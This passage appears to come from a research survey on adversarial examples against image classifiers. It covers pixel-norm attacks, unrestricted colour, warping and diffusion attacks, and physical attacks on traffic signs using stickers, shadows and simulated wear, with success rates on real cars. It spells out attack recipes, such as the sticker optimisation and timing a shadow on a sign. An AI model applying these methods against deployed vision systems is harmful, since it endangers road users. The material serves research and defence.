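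They offer a geometric reason. The length of the loss gradient determines how much a small L2 change can raise the loss, and its component in the colour directions determines how much a small colour change can. The gradient must also extend far enough in some direction that separates the classes. Suppose this direction is a vector of length 5, made of 3 units of colour and 4 units of everything else, and its dot product with the gradient must be at least 20. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement has length 4. If the gradient may not contain any colour, the shortest has length 5, so making the model ignore colour leaves it 25% more exposed to small L2 changes.

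The argument holds only for very small changes, and it assumes that colour carries some of the information the model needs, as it does in many photographs. Within those limits, the argument explains how two attacks can conflict even though neither changes the right answer.

A defence test can also overstate robustness if it omits attacks that would succeed. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together. It seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that follow gradients, but its accuracy was only 52% once they added attacks that need no gradients. Training had flattened the loss around the images, so attacks had no useful gradient to follow even where an allowed perturbation would have caused a wrong answer.

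### Whether the cause is the same

We can't say that two attacks have different causes without knowing what causes each, and researchers still disagree about what causes the familiar kind. Goodfellow and colleagues used linear arithmetic to show how small changes add up, but this doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people don't see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each training image slightly towards a wrong class and changed its label to that class. A picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" was labelled a cat, though a person would still obviously see a dog. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it classified unaltered photographs correctly.

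The network could not have learned this from the dogs and cats that people see in the pictures, because those didn't match the labels. The perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their class. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them. On this account, a network fooled by a perturbation is relying on real evidence that people don't use, rather than malfunctioning.

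The 10,000 weak clues are a simple example of non-robust features, but they are non-robust against an L∞ attacker and robust against an L1 attacker. The strong clue is the opposite. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the attack, so two attacks can exploit different features even if both succeed for the same general reason.

A newer account looks for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions have to overlap. This is called superposition. The network's reading of feature j is then

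reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

where a is how strongly a feature is present and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. Ordinary images contain few features at a time, so the sum stays small. But suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. An attacker who raises each of these by only 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading of j without touching j itself.

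Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an invented task where they could recompute the right answer after every attack. The input holds evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change to the input that changed the network's answer also changed the right answer. When the network had fewer numbers than classes, the classes' representations overlapped and attacks succeeded. PGD found almost exactly the perturbations that the overlaps predicted. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features similarly, and 5% of the time when it didn't.

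The evidence from image classifiers is thinner. Stevinson and colleagues checked whether overlaps in a network's last layer predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two numbers, but 0.16 when they allowed ten numbers. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that these correlations involve only overlaps in the last layer and don't test features recovered from inside the network.

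Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause. They found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small artificial networks, and saw indirect signs of the same effect in a real image classifier. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't show that it causes the vulnerability there. They also use superposition to explain the mislabelled-pictures result. They suggest that a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features, and that a new network can learn from that mixture. If so, the two accounts may partly describe the same thing.

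For now, the cause test works better as a comparison, since we can't settle the question by naming the cause of each attack. If an explanation of the familiar kind also predicts the new examples, they probably don't need a separate cause, but they may need one if it makes no prediction about them.

### An easy case: L2 against L∞

Nobody regards L2 and L∞ attacks as different kinds of adversarial example, so a reasonable set of tests should keep them together.

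The definitions of L2 and L∞ attacks differ only in the shape of the budget. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 2 for L2 and 0.3 for L∞. Turning one black pixel white measures 1 in both norms, which is within the L2 budget but over the L∞ one. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within the L∞ budget but measures 8.4 in L2, which is over that budget. Under either budget, a successful attack changes the model's answer without changing the correct one.

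L∞ and L2 attackers also have the same action space, since both add a small amount to an image's pixels. No single pixel can change by more than the L2 size of the whole perturbation, so a large enough L∞ budget covers every L2 attack. PGD needs only two changes to work for L2. It moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed step, and when the perturbation is too large, it scales down the whole perturbation instead of clipping individual pixels.

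In the defence test, robustness largely carries over on ImageNet at moderate budgets, but not on MNIST. The MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L∞ attacks kept about 91% accuracy against them but only 11.3% against L2 attacks, barely better than the 8.5% of an undefended network. Their L2-trained network had 0.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks.

The L∞-trained network learned a defence that suits MNIST, where most pixels are completely black. Its first layer ignores any brightness below about 0.3. An L∞ attack can't push a black pixel past that threshold, but an L2 attack can by concentrating its changes on a few pixels. The gap therefore reflects what this defence blocks, and is poor evidence that L2 attacks exploit a separate weakness in ordinary networks.

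L2 and L∞ attacks also seem to have the same cause. An undefended network fails against both, and Stevinson and colleagues used PGD with both norms in their work on superposition. The proof about strong and weak clues covers L∞ against L1 but doesn't extend to L∞ against L2. However, Tramèr and Boneh cite an earlier proof that robustness to L2 and to L∞ can conflict for points on two spheres, so some conflict between them is possible in principle.

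Of the five tests, only defence gives any real sign of a difference between L2 and L∞, and it does so on one dataset but not on another. Many candidates for a new kind come with evidence that existing defences fail against them. That evidence alone makes a candidate no more distinct than an L2 attack on a network trained against L∞.

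## Visible changes that keep the meaning of the image

An attacker can turn a photograph of a red car green, tilt it or bend it slightly, and anyone who looks at it will still call it a car. These changes are far too large for any ordinary Lp budget, so researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that researchers used the term loosely and proposed a stricter definition. It starts with a picture x that has exactly one right label, which the model gives, and a change that no Lp norm on the pixels describes. The altered picture x′ must then meet three conditions:

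1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label.
3. When people rate how modified x′ looks, their average rating is within a tolerance Δ of the average for real pictures from the same source.

The third condition only requires x′ to look as real as the other pictures in the collection. It doesn't have to look like a good photograph, since many ImageNet pictures are old and badly lit.

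### How the attacks change a picture

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, relied on the fact that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Their attack adds one number to every pixel's hue (its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1) and another to every pixel's saturation (how colourful it is), but leaves its value (how bright it is) unchanged. For example, moving the hue a third of the way round the wheel turns a red pixel with red, green and blue levels of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 into a green one with levels of 0.2, 1 and 0.2. Two of the levels change by 0.8, about 25 times the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

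Hosseini and Poovendran's attack tries random hue shifts, together with saturation shifts that start at zero and may grow with each attempt, until the model errs or 1,000 attempts have failed. This cut the accuracy of an undefended VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift was enough to make the network err on more than 14% of the pictures. Although colour is rarely needed to tell a ship from a frog, it can be needed to tell a lemon from a lime, and the study didn't ask people to label the altered pictures.

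Three numbers describe how a picture is rotated and shifted: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, looking for one that fooled the network. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Following the gradient worked much less well, because the loss has many peaks as the three numbers vary and a gradient method tends to climb the nearest one. For small pixel perturbations, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that the gradient method PGD reached similar losses from almost any starting point.

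*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a more flexible attack, known as stAdv, which moves each pixel by its own small amount. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) writes out the calculation, which runs like this:

1. Choose a starting displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) for every pixel i of the new picture. It points to the place in the original where the pixel gets its colour.
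2. Build the warped picture. The place usually falls between pixels, so average the nearest ones, giving closer pixels more weight. A point three tenths of the way from a pixel of brightness 0.2 to a neighbour of brightness 0.8 gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.
3. Compute two penalties. L_adv is high while the model resists the attack, and L_flow measures how unevenly neighbouring pixels move:

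   L_flow = Σᵢ Σⱼ √((Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ)² + (Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)²), where j runs over the neighbours of i.

4. Compute the gradient of L_adv + τ · L_flow with respect to the displacements, and move each displacement a little in the direction that lowers the sum. The number τ sets how much smoothness counts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model errs and the sum stops falling.

L_flow measures only how differently neighbouring pixels move. Shifting the whole picture five pixels to the left therefore adds nothing to L_flow, although it changes most of the pixel values, while moving one pixel away from its neighbours adds a lot. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people found the warped pictures more similar to the originals than pictures made with FGSM or another Lp attack.

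Bhattad and colleagues (2020) used existing image-editing tools to change colour and texture. Their texture attack, tAdv, blends the texture of another picture into the original. Their colour attack, cAdv, uses a network already trained to colour photographs. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), cAdv varies the colour hints given to this network and where they apply. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), it also groups the picture's colours into clusters and changes those with relatively high entropy, a measure of unpredictability. *Natural Color Fool* presents its own attack, NCF, which recolours parts of a scene using a library of realistic colours, then refines the result with the gradient of a substitute model.

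The newest attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Many of these models work on a latent code, a compressed description of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels. The attacker runs the process backwards to find a code that reproduces a given photograph, then adjusts the code until the classifier makes a mistake. *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks only in the later steps, which add detail, because the early steps fix the layout and the object's shape. It also limits the attack to the part of the picture that holds the object.

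In those later steps, they also change the model's text prompt to name a similar class. One illustration pairs a photograph of a lorikeet with a prompt for a cockatoo. The attack fooled three undefended networks at least 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues judged the pictures with automatic measures of image quality, but only people can tell whether a lorikeet steered towards "cockatoo" has come to look like a cockatoo, which would make the classifier's new answer right.

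### Adversarial examples as samples

All these attacks have to fool the classifier while keeping the picture recognisable. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, express the two aims as a product of probability distributions:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′).

The victim distribution, p_vic, gives high probability to pictures that the classifier labels the way the attacker wants. The distance distribution, p_dis, gives high probability to pictures that resemble the original. An adversarial example is a sample from the product of the two, so it is likely to have high probability under both.

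This is closely related to the older way of making adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum, c₁D + c₂F, where D is the distance from the original and F is a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. If p_dis is proportional to exp(−c₁D) and p_vic to exp(−c₂F), their product is proportional to exp(−(c₁D + c₂F)), which is largest where the sum is smallest. For example, if c₁D is 1 and c₂F is 5 for one picture, and they are 3 and 1 for another, the sums are 6 and 4, so the second picture is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

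When D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the original. The familiar attack thus assumes that an image loses the original's meaning as it moves away in L2 distance, whatever the direction. Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generative model that has learned which changes keep the meaning. For a handwritten digit, they train the model on shifted, rotated and bent copies of that digit. For a photograph, they fine-tune a diffusion model on that one photograph.

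They compared the methods on an adversarially trained MNIST network, tuning each one so that people still recognised the original digit about 90% of the time. PGD fooled the network on 25.3% of attempts, stAdv on 29.4% and their own method on 100%. The 100% figure reflects a procedure that throws away failed samples. Their method still had an advantage, though a much smaller one, on another adversarially trained network that they hadn't used to make the pictures. It succeeded 18.5% of the time there, and PGD 7.2%.

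The product also helps explain why attacks on robust networks can change the right answer. An adversarially trained network has learned the shapes of digits well enough that samples from its victim distribution look like the target digit. With a Gaussian p_dis, the attack can therefore draw traces of that digit over the original. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with stAdv. When they pushed the attack until most examples just fooled the network, most of the altered 1s took the shape of the target class. Those images belong in case (c), where the right answer and the model's answer have both changed.

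### Whether people notice

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people could spot the changes made by six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours (the hue and saturation shift, cAdv and NCF), and three use diffusion models (DiffAttack, ACA and Zhang and colleagues' AdvPP). All six targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly and with high confidence.

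The 346 participants first passed a colour-vision test and a comprehension check. Each then rated 50 real pictures and 50 pictures altered by one of the attacks, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because finding no difference with a common significance test doesn't prove that two sets of pictures look alike. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than Δ, here set at 0.2 rating points, and requires evidence to reject it.

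| Attack | Average rating of altered pictures | Average rating of real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the attacks passed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. Newer methods weren't always better, since the altered pictures from the 2018 colour shift had a higher average rating than those from four of the five later attacks.

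These people were looking for alterations, and half of the pictures they rated were altered, so someone glancing at a photograph online would probably notice less. Fazlija and colleagues also note that attacking a robust network may require more obvious changes. But Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with an undefended ResNet-50. They showed people an original and its altered version together and asked which one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, people would choose wrongly about half the time. People chose wrongly for 31.2% of AdvPP's pairs at its least noticeable setting, 16.9% of cAdv's and 2.6% of NCF's.

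Automatic measures are a poor substitute for asking people. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one score that ranked the NCF attack first, although people found its changes the most obvious. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, flagged 94.7% of NCF's pictures as modified but only 29.5% of those from the AdvPP attack.

The study tested the third condition of the definition but not the first, since participants rated how modified a picture looked and didn't say what it showed. An image can meet the third condition without meeting the first. For example, if an attacker replaced a photograph of a dog with a real photograph of a cat, nobody would rate it as modified. This matters for ACA in particular, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

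### Whether it matters that people notice

If an unrestricted adversarial example must meet all three conditions, the typical output of these six attacks doesn't qualify. The study compares averages, so some individual pictures may still meet them. But a definition that excludes most of what well-known attacks produce is probably too narrow.

Hosseini and Poovendran require only that people still see the same object and that the model's answer changes. This suits an attacker who needs only to preserve content. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who pirates a boxing broadcast, whose viewers will put up with odd colours. Whether the change must also be imperceptible depends on where the attack takes place. It must be if a person inspects the input before the model acts on it, or might look at it later and become suspicious.

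Whether anybody notices the change also has little to do with how the model fails. A classifier that calls a green car a frog makes the same mistake whether or not people see that the car has been recoloured. We can therefore drop the third condition when deciding whether these attacks are a new kind. The first two conditions, that the right answer stays the same and that the model's answer changes, describe a sensitivity-based adversarial example, so the candidate isn't new by the definition test.

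### An old attack in new coordinates

The action-space test gives a different result, because the old budgets don't describe what the attacker is doing. An L∞ budget of 0.8 would allow the hue shift in the earlier example, but it would also let the attacker paint over the car with something else. No budget on pixel values can allow all these recolourings and rotations without also allowing changes of meaning.

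The search itself is usually familiar. Let z be the latent code of the original and G the decoder that turns a code into a picture. The attacker looks for

max over δ of L(θ, G(z + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

If G left its input unchanged, this would be the standard attack from the first section. When G changes its input, the attacker can treat G and the classifier as one larger network and run PGD on that network's input. Fazlija and colleagues note that several recent attacks use Lp budgets in latent space, but still call them unrestricted because the pixels can change by any amount. Rotations are similar, except that the attacker changes three numbers instead of a latent code, each within a limit. Gradients work badly for rotations, but the attacker can try all 775 combinations instead.

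For pixel changes, a small enough Lp budget ε is a good reason to give the changed image the original's label, because nobody can see the difference. The same algorithm can be used in latent space, but a small step there may change the picture a great deal, so the step's size alone doesn't show that the object is still the same.

### What pixel-level training protects against

The best evidence for a new kind of adversarial example comes from networks trained against small perturbations. Hosseini and Poovendran tried their colour shift on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, nearly as low as that of the undefended VGG16. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar result with rotations. Engstrom and colleagues call robustness to pixel changes and robustness to spatial changes "largely orthogonal".

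Results on ImageNet look rather different. The table compares attack success rates on undefended and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The figures for undefended models come from Zhang and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues, and those for adversarially trained models come from Fazlija and colleagues.

| Attack | Success on undefended ResNet-50 | Success on adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
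|---|---|---|
| NCF | 90–94% | 92.2% |
| DiffAttack | 96% | 45.2% |
| ACA | 90% | 42.8% |
| cAdv | 93–97% | 30.8% |
| AdvPP | 85–91% | 8.1% |

The experiments used different photographs and settings, and Fazlija and colleagues chose pictures that their network was confident about, so part of the drop may not be due to adversarial training. Still, the success rates of four of the five attacks fell by at least half. The colour shift that fooled Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on most pictures worked on only 14.2% of the pictures Fazlija and colleagues chose.

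Zhang and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, since they tested the same altered pictures on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two other networks. These were transfer attacks, made without access to either network. Adversarial training lowered their success rates by 11.2 to 26.5 percentage points, depending on the attack and the network, and NCF's success rate fell too. Pixel-level adversarial training therefore gives some protection on ImageNet, but most of these attacks still succeed more than 40% of the time.

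One possible reason is that some of these attacks still rely on fine detail. Fazlija and colleagues observed that AdvPP subtly sharpens edges and that DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, while NCF often spreads strong colour over the whole picture. A network trained to ignore small pixel changes might well resist sharpened edges better than a strong colour change. This explanation would fit the ImageNet results, but those experiments were not designed to test it.

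Recent defences try to cover both pixel-level and meaning-preserving attacks. Xie and colleagues trained networks against five attacks at once: L∞, L2, the colour attack ACE, stAdv and GPGD, which changes a picture through the latent variables of a generative model. The results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 include Mean-AT, which averages the losses from all five attacks during training, and PUAT, which uses its own training method based on generated unrestricted examples.

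| Accuracy under | TaFD (Xie and colleagues) | Mean-AT | PUAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.5% | 92.1% | 79.3% |
| L∞ | 33.3% | 19.5% | 25.5% |
| L2 | 51.0% | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| ACE (colour) | 67.5% | 59.8% | 1.2% |
| stAdv (warping) | 41.1% | 40.6% | 3.6% |
| GPGD (latent) | 75.3% | 69.0% | 31.5% |
| Average of five attacks | 53.6% | 47.9% | 23.2% |

TaFD had the best average here and on two harder datasets, but it reached only 28.8% on CIFAR-100 and 14.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These averages overstate the robustness of any defence, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. On CIFAR-10, TaFD's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 33.3%. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard is more than twice as accurate against L∞ attacks with the same budget, although differences in network size and training data may explain part of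 the gap.

PUAT's results are also evidence against treating unrestricted attacks as one new kind. PUAT resists latent changes somewhat but gives almost no protection against colour changes or warps. If a defence's failure to carry over from one attack to another were enough to make the second a new kind, then colour, warping and latent attacks would each have to be a separate kind.

Xie and colleagues also found that Lp perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, while ACE produces broad shifts of colour, and that measurements of these patterns sort the five attacks into separate clusters. The clusters alone don't show that ACE is a new kind, because the measurements separate L2 from L∞ just as clearly, and nobody regards those as different kinds.

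### Missing examples or a different weakness

Colour shifts may exploit a more ordinary weakness than small perturbations do. An undefended network may fail on a purple frog largely because its training pictures contained so few purple frogs. When Hosseini and Poovendran retrained VGG16 with randomly colour-shifted pictures, its accuracy under their attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while its clean accuracy fell by about 4 points. Random examples had helped far less against small perturbations. Training on random noise made almost no difference to how often Goodfellow and colleagues could fool their MNIST network.

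This doesn't yet show that the causes differ. A colour shift takes two numbers to specify, so random examples soon cover most of the possibilities, while a perturbation of an MNIST digit takes 784, one per pixel. The same weakness could therefore be easy to train away for colour shifts but hard for perturbations.

Rotations and shifts are a useful check because only three numbers describe them. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures largely solved the problem on MNIST but helped only slightly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It helped more to train on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture and let the network vote over several transformed copies of each test picture. Their best ImageNet model was 56% accurate under the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a network trained with random transformations. A shortage of rotated examples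 can't be the whole explanation, since the network trained with random transformations had seen plenty of them and still failed on the worst ones.

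## Changes to real objects and scenes

An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign usually can't edit the images inside the car's computer, but he can put stickers on the sign for the car's camera to photograph. This gives him less control over the pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the difficulties. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light varies. The attacker can alter the sign but not the street behind it. A change too faint for the camera to record has no effect, and a printer can't reproduce every colour.

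On the other hand, the attacker doesn't need to make the change invisible. Drivers often see graffiti, dirt and shadows on signs, and seldom wonder how they got there.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

A printed adversarial picture can still fool a classifier when photographed straight on with a phone, but a small change of angle or light often ruins the effect. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) solved this with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that optimizes each example to fool the classifier across many views at once.

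Let x be the original colour pattern on an object's surface, and x′ the attacker's version. Let t be a transformation that turns the pattern into the picture the classifier receives, for example by rotating the object, dimming the light and adding camera noise. T is a probability distribution over such transformations. For a wrong label y* of his choice, the attacker looks for the x′ that

maximises E[log P(y* | t(x′))], with E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε,

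where E is the average over transformations drawn from T, and d measures how different two pictures look. In words, he wants the one pattern that does best on average over the viewing conditions. The limit ε applies to the pictures that come out of the transformation, since those are what the viewer or the classifier receives.

The search is PGD with two changes. At every step, the attacker draws random viewing conditions and follows the gradient of the loss averaged over them. The attacker also replaces the fixed limit on perturbation size with a penalty for visible difference.

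The logarithm steers the search away from patterns that work from only one side. Suppose one pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithms are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the second pattern scores higher under EOT.

Athalye and colleagues used a colour 3D printer to make a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16 and got it right in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

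Robustness to a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. The method also depends on how well T matches the real world. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that EOT improves how attackers make a pattern but leaves open how well the finished pattern works once it is in place.

### Stickers and patches

Eykholt and colleagues used the same kind of average to design stickers for a stop sign. They looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

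λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)].

The last term is the average loss for the target label over pictures xᵢ of the sign, some of them real photographs from different distances and angles. Tᵢ moves the stickers along with the sign in each picture. M is a mask that is 1 where the stickers go and 0 elsewhere. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together each sticker colour's distances from all the colours a printer can make, so a printable colour adds nothing to the score. To place the mask, they first ran the attack on the whole sign, favouring changes to few pixels, then put the stickers where those changes were concentrated.

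The researchers attacked a classifier they had built, which recognised 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy. In the laboratory, they photographed a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 pictures, though sometimes narrowly. In one picture, it gave that label a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Stickers made to look like graffiti worked from 10 of the 15 positions. The researchers then filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the black and white stickers produced the "Speed Limit 45" label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

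Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every frame by hand before classifying it. With more random cropping, the classifier output the target label about 70% of the time and any wrong label about 90% of the time. A working car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that another group found these stickers didn't fool the best detectors of the time. However, Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack later succeeded.

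A sticker for a stop sign has to suit that sign, but *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a round patch that makes classifiers label almost any scene "toaster". The researchers optimized the patch's average effect across photographs, positions, rotations and sizes. When they put a printed copy on a table next to a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from labelling the scene a banana with 97% confidence to labelling it a toaster with 99% confidence.

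This demonstration used a patch made with full knowledge of the classifier. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose model wasn't used to make it, but only when the patch took up a large part of the picture.

### Shadows and wear

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on the sign, without touching the sign itself. To plan the shadow, they drew a triangle on a picture of the sign and multiplied the lightness inside it by k, leaving the other colour values unchanged. They set k to 0.43, the average they measured in photographs of real shadows. Their search then moved the triangle's corners, using only the classifier's confidence scores, until the label changed.

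In simulation, this fooled one classifier on 98.23% of US signs and another on 90.47% of German ones, after about 90 to 130 tries per sign on average. Outdoors, they filmed a shaded "Speed Limit 25" sign with a camera moving towards it. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong, and answered "Speed Limit 35" in 95.91% of them. This test covered only one sign in one video, and they again marked the sign's position by hand. The attack also needs a single strong light source. But the sun moves predictably, so an attacker could fix the cardboard where its shadow would fall on the sign at a chosen time. In one simulation, a classifier mistook a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign for about two minutes around 8:30 a.m.

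Training on randomly placed shadows raised the share of signs on which the attack failed from under 2% to 40.9% for the US classifier, and from 9.5% to 25.6% for the German one. These gains are smaller than one might expect, given that the attacker chooses only six coordinates.

Rust and peeling paint stay on a sign until someone repairs it, whereas a shadow disappears when the light changes. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator represents each style of damage as a list of numbers. Their attack starts with a random style and changes its numbers in increasingly large steps until the classifier mislabels the damaged sign.

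The paper compares this attack with three others on eight classifiers and two sets of signs. Thirty-two people also rated how realistic the pictures looked on a scale of 1 to 5, and real signs scored 4.17.

| Attack | Average success, first set | Average success, second set | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear and damage | 91.4% | 93.3% | 3.66 |
| Reflected light | 86.5% | 85.4% | not rated |
| Shadow | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.66 |
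| Laser beam | 70.1% | 59.7% | 2.17 |

The low rating for shadows is surprising because Zhong and colleagues chose them for looking natural. But these shadows were simulated, and real ones might have been rated higher. People also rated only how realistic the signs looked, not whether they could still read them, and enough rust can make a "50" unreadable.

Irshad and colleagues tested the attack physically by printing clean and damaged versions of a "50" sign and photographing them indoors and outdoors. The printed damage still fooled a classifier, but printing a picture of damage is much easier than corroding a metal sign in exactly the right places. Training on such damage lowered the attack's success rate to around 50% on the first set of signs and raised accuracy on clean signs.

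### Unusual poses

An attacker can also turn an object over without changing its surface or lighting. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this by rendering detailed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background. An object's pose is its position and rotation, each described by three numbers. The Inception-v3 classifier was right 83.23% of the time on ordinary views, but on random poses its accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%.

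That second figure probably exaggerates the problem. The random poses include objects very near the camera and very far from it, which people might not recognise either, and Alcorn and colleagues think that naming an object in an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. Their second experiment is more convincing because it started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one number at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, and few people would fail to recognise a fire truck after such a small tilt.

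Random search is often enough to find a pose that fools a classifier. When Alcorn and colleagues aimed for particular wrong labels, random search succeeded in 78% of attempts for the median pair of object and label, and following an estimated gradient succeeded in 92%. Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled two other ImageNet classifiers more than 99% of the time, and a detector trained on different photographs 75.5% of the time. Small pixel perturbations transfer far less reliably between models.

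Adversarial training helped a network recognize the objects it trained on, but the improvement didn't generalize to new objects. After AlexNet trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error rate on seven objects it hadn't trained on was still 89.2%.

### Tests on real cars

Most of these experiments attacked classifiers that researchers had trained themselves or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, the traffic sign reader in a car on the road. The results of the broadest test since then are much less alarming.

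In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four recent car models from best-selling brands. They prepared each attack on two public detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on a sunny afternoon.

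The attacks succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the rest, a success rate of 6.67%. The original publications reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacker hadn't seen. The published rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, at 18.9%, succeeded in one. Both successful combinations used the stop sign and the same car.

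Wang and colleagues found a possible reason, which is that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

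Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while an attack with just a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

This can't be the whole explanation. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car that didn't retain signs, and the car on which two of them worked did retain signs. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the public ones.

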